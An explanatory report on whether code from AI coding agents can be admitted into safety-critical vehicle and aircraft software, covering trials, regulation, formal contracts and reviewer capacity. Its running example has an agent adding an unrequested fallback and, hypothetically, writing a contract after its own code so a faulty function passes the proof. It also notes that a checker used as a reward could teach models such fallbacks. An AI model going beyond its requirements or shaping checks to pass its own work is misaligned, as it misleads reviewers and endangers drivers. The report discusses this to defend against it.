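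Such a checker could score the agent's version of `battery_temperature` higher than the original because it handles the missing value immediately. Using this score as a training reward could teach a model to add more unrequested fallbacks.

In C++, where more of the rules concern AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest coding violations. Training on the company's code brought Qwen closer to them, but Zinovyeva and colleagues consider the differences between the versions of Qwen too small to rank them. They didn't test whether any of the generated code worked, and all three models are older than what companies would use now.

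Nine of AUMOVIO's developers also tried the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. It has separate tools for writing, editing and checking code, so a developer can run the check instead of leaving that decision to the agent. They also used it on code that people had written. One of the nine thought the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five thought it did most of the time.

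## Deciding whether to admit agent-written code to safety-critical software

AUMOVIO's trial is a long way from putting an assistant's code into a car. Before doing that, a company needs to know what regulators will accept, how much a formal proof can establish, and whether its engineers can still check everything the agent writes.

### Who uses language models, and for what

Most of the examples that aerospace companies and researchers have published concern documents. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes fine-tuned language models that write requirements under DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) deals with certification paperwork. In September 2026, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, chose ten finalists for an AI competition. One was Xcert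 AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Published work on vehicle software comes closer to product code. AUMOVIO had models rewrite functions from its production software, and the truck maker Scania tested whether models could write its embedded code from specifications.

Outside safety-critical software, engineers use AI assistants mainly to write code. A report by eu-LISA, an EU agency that runs large IT systems, cites a study in which 85 percent of respondents used them for new code and about 60 percent for tests and documentation. Safety-critical companies may use them more for tests and documentation than for code, but published examples can't show how common each use is, because companies have little reason to announce that an agent wrote part of a product such as a brake controller.

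In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) considers qualifying a language model under DO-330 infeasible for now. He says a team using an unqualified model needs full traceability and a record of its reviews. Seres works for Astra Labs, a vendor in this field.

### What regulators have said

Most official work on AI in aviation concerns AI used in the aircraft or in its operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that a neural network that spots other aircraft is part of the product, so regulators also have to assess its training data. A coding agent is used during development and produces ordinary source code, which people can read, test and trace.

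In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that learn from data and assist people or work with them. EASA plans to extend the rules to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. EASA's (2026) draft guidance, released in June, also covers more techniques, as well as systems that can operate with no person present.

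A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September is more relevant to coding agents. It suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that a company relying on the output in safety-related work without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already has a similar rule.

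The paper doesn't mention code generation, and EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion, not as a rule. More may follow, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

The FAA appears to have published no guidance specifically on AI-written code. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concerns AI in aircraft and operations. In 2021, a task force of EASA and FAA officials and industry representatives reported on criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C, but a company proposing one would still have to show that its process gives enough assurance.

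The closest thing to official guidance on coding agents may come from ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to a June presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety applications. Until ISO publishes the standard, companies have to apply general rules on tools that weren't written with coding agents in mind.

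### What a formal proof can settle

Tests check selected inputs. A formal proof covers every input that a specification allows. For C code, engineers can write the specification in ACSL, a language of logical statements that sit in comments above a function. A proof program then tries to show that the code meets them. A contract for the battery sensor's function might look like this:

```c
/*@ requires -32768 <= signal <= 32767;
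    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == signal / 10;
*/
int32_t battery_temperature(int32_t signal);
```

The `requires` line states what the caller must guarantee, and `assigns \nothing` means the function must not change any data outside itself. The `ensures` line defines the correct result. The agent's version returns 0 when the cable is loose, but the contract specifies −3,276, so the proof fails. The tests for REQ-7 missed this fault because nobody had thought to try a missing signal.

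Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, tested whether language models could write code that passes such a proof. Their framework, spec2code, combines a model with "critics", programs that check its code and produce feedback for another attempt or for further training. In their first experiment, which left out the feedback, they gave the models different combinations of ACSL and ordinary language for three industrial cases from Scania, and found that the models could still produce formally correct code.

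Three cases with models from 2024 show that this is possible, but not that a manufacturer can rely on it. The method also shifts human effort to writing a specification precise enough for a proof program to use.

A later approach to producing such code, *AutoICE* (2025), uses an evolutionary search in which a model writes variants of a program and the search builds on the better ones. *CASP* (2025) provides a dataset for evaluating formal verification of C code. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) extends contracts to requirements beyond what a function computes.

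A low success rate would be tolerable in this kind of work, because a failed proof is visible and the team can discard the code and try again. Code that passes its proof and is still unsafe is much more dangerous, and a wrong contract can produce exactly that. Suppose the agent writes the contract after writing its own code:

```c
/*@ ensures signal == NO_SIGNAL ==> \result == 0;
    ensures signal != NO_SIGNAL ==> \result == signal / 10;
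*/
```

The proof now succeeds, and the pump still stays off when the cable comes loose. A less obvious mistake would be to add `requires signal != NO_SIGNAL` to the original contract. The proof would then not cover the loose cable, and both versions of the function would pass. The caller would become responsible for handling a missing signal, so someone would have to verify the caller too.

Some of these errors begin in the requirement. *Beyond Code* (2026), a Computing Research Association workshop report, warns that natural language is ambiguous and that intent is lost in translation to code. REQ-7 specifies whole degrees but not whether 20.7 °C should become 20 or 21, or what should happen when there is no signal. If an agent translates the requirement into a contract, it makes those decisions, and every later proof assumes they are correct.

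A proof also doesn't restrict how the code is structured. An agent could wrap the conversion in three needless functions and still satisfy the contract. The contract above doesn't limit running time or memory either, and the proof assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly.

### Can the human checks keep up?

Supporters of admitting agent-written code can point out that certification already assumes that programmers make mistakes, and that assessors examine requirements, tests, reviews and records. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, qualifying a tool is meant to ensure that it does a task as well as a person would. *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation* (Camacho and Krilenko, 2026) argues that incorrect AI code is a familiar problem, and that testing and review already deal with it much as they do with code from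 less experienced developers.

Agents might also make the evidence less work to produce. They could suggest the fourth test for the pump, look for requirements without tests, and draft the links between requirements and code.

Some of this help is safer than the rest. A useless test input wastes a few minutes of the team's time, but a wrong expected result can hide a fault, as in the test that expects 0 when the sensor is disconnected. Trace links can also mislead. The comment above the agent's `battery_temperature` cites REQ-7, so a tool that only looks for identifiers would accept the whole function, including the fallback that isn't in REQ-7.

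Sceptics worry more about the reviewers. Camacho and Krilenko consider volume the main difficulty, because an agent can write hundreds or thousands of lines a day and reviewers can't keep up. They work for Parasoft, which sells automatic checks as part of the solution.

The volume of agent-written code is probably less of a problem in safety-critical software than in an online shop, because the requirements limit what the product has to do. An agent that works five times faster should therefore finish sooner rather than produce five times as much code. But bloated code can still multiply the work, because someone has to review, trace and test every needless statement.

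Experienced reviewers are also scarce. The IEEE Computer Society reports that companies increasingly rely on senior engineers to oversee AI-written code, and that these engineers are already close to overwhelmed.

Using an agent may make engineers worse at checking its work. In a randomized trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar library, some with AI help. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* reports that both groups took about the same time, but the AI users averaged 50 percent on a later comprehension quiz and the others 67 percent. Scientific American reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, and that engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who just had it write the code. Reviewing a patch differs from learning a library, but finding a silent fallback takes similar skills. This is a good reason to give the review to someone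 other than the engineer who worked with the agent.

A survey on complex codebases seems to support the sceptics. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it for Undo, which sells debugging technology. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. In *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Undo's co-founder Law writes that 79 percent of engineering leaders see no faster releases, and that nine in ten say understanding and debugging take longer in complex environments such as C and C++ codebases. These figures probably come from the same survey.

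The second figure compares complex code with simpler code, not agents' code with people's, so it is weak evidence about agents. Both figures are managers' opinions. Undo has a direct interest in them because it sells recordings of a program's execution that help agents find the cause of a bug, as Techzine's *Undo adds control-Z factor to AI coding agent root cause analysis* describes.

The supporters are right that the rules allow agent-written code if the evidence is good enough, but a signed review is poor evidence if the reviewer was tired or didn't understand the code, as the sceptics argue. EASA's September paper makes a similar point about AI systems in general, warning that people may trust them too much and that putting "a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

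A company can measure how well its own checks work by planting known faults in some patches, including unrequested fallbacks and tests with wrong expected results. It counts how many its reviewers catch, then removes the rest. If they catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. Twenty faults are therefore enough to expose a poor process but too few to show that a process is good enough for a braking system.

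### A decision procedure by criticality

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence, and no regulator or standard prescribes it. It is stricter than DO-178C, which would allow an agent's code at Level A after full verification.

1. Set the software's level by the usual hazard analysis, as if a person were going to write the code.
2. Decide where the agent's output will go. At any level, an agent can draft documents, suggest test inputs and write internal scripts, as long as a person checks anything that becomes safety evidence. A script that decides whether a test has passed needs the same care as any other verification tool, because an error in it can hide faults in the product.
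3. If the output is product code, use the table to decide whether to admit it. The standards define their levels differently, so the rows match only roughly.
4. Reject any patch with a branch that no requirement or documented design decision explains. The engineer who approves a patch must be able to explain it without asking the agent.
5. Keep planting faults after the agent's first code goes in. Choose a minimum catch rate in advance, and stop admitting agents' code if reviewers fall below it or their backlog keeps growing.

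| Criticality | Levels | Agent-written product code | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | DO-178C Level E, IEC 62304 Class A, car software with no ASIL | Yes | Ordinary tests and human review |
| Middle | DO-178C Levels D and C, ASIL A and B, SIL 1 and 2, IEC 62304 Class B | Yes, in small patches | Someone who hasn't seen the code sets the expected test results; tests run every line, even where the standard doesn't require it; a second engineer reviews the patch |
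| Highest | DO-178C Levels B and A, ASIL C and D, SIL 3 and 4, IEC 62304 Class C | Only small functions that a contract can fully describe | An engineer writes the contract before seeing the code; the proof succeeds; people independent of the author carry out all the verification that the standard requires |

The last row is strict because the published experiments don't show how often agents produce acceptable code at these levels. A company that has collected its own data on this at the middle levels, including the results of its planted faults, would have grounds to relax that row.

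Suppose the hazard analysis rates the battery's cooling ASIL C. An agent may draft `battery_temperature`, because an engineer can specify the function completely in a contract. To write the contract, the engineer has to decide what the function should return when the signal is missing. If that value has to trigger the monitor, it can't be 0, so the agent's fallback of 0 would fail the proof.

In this case the agent saves almost no work, because the contract is longer than the function's one line of code. The procedure is more useful for functions whose purpose is easier to state than to program. For example, a sorting function's contract only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.
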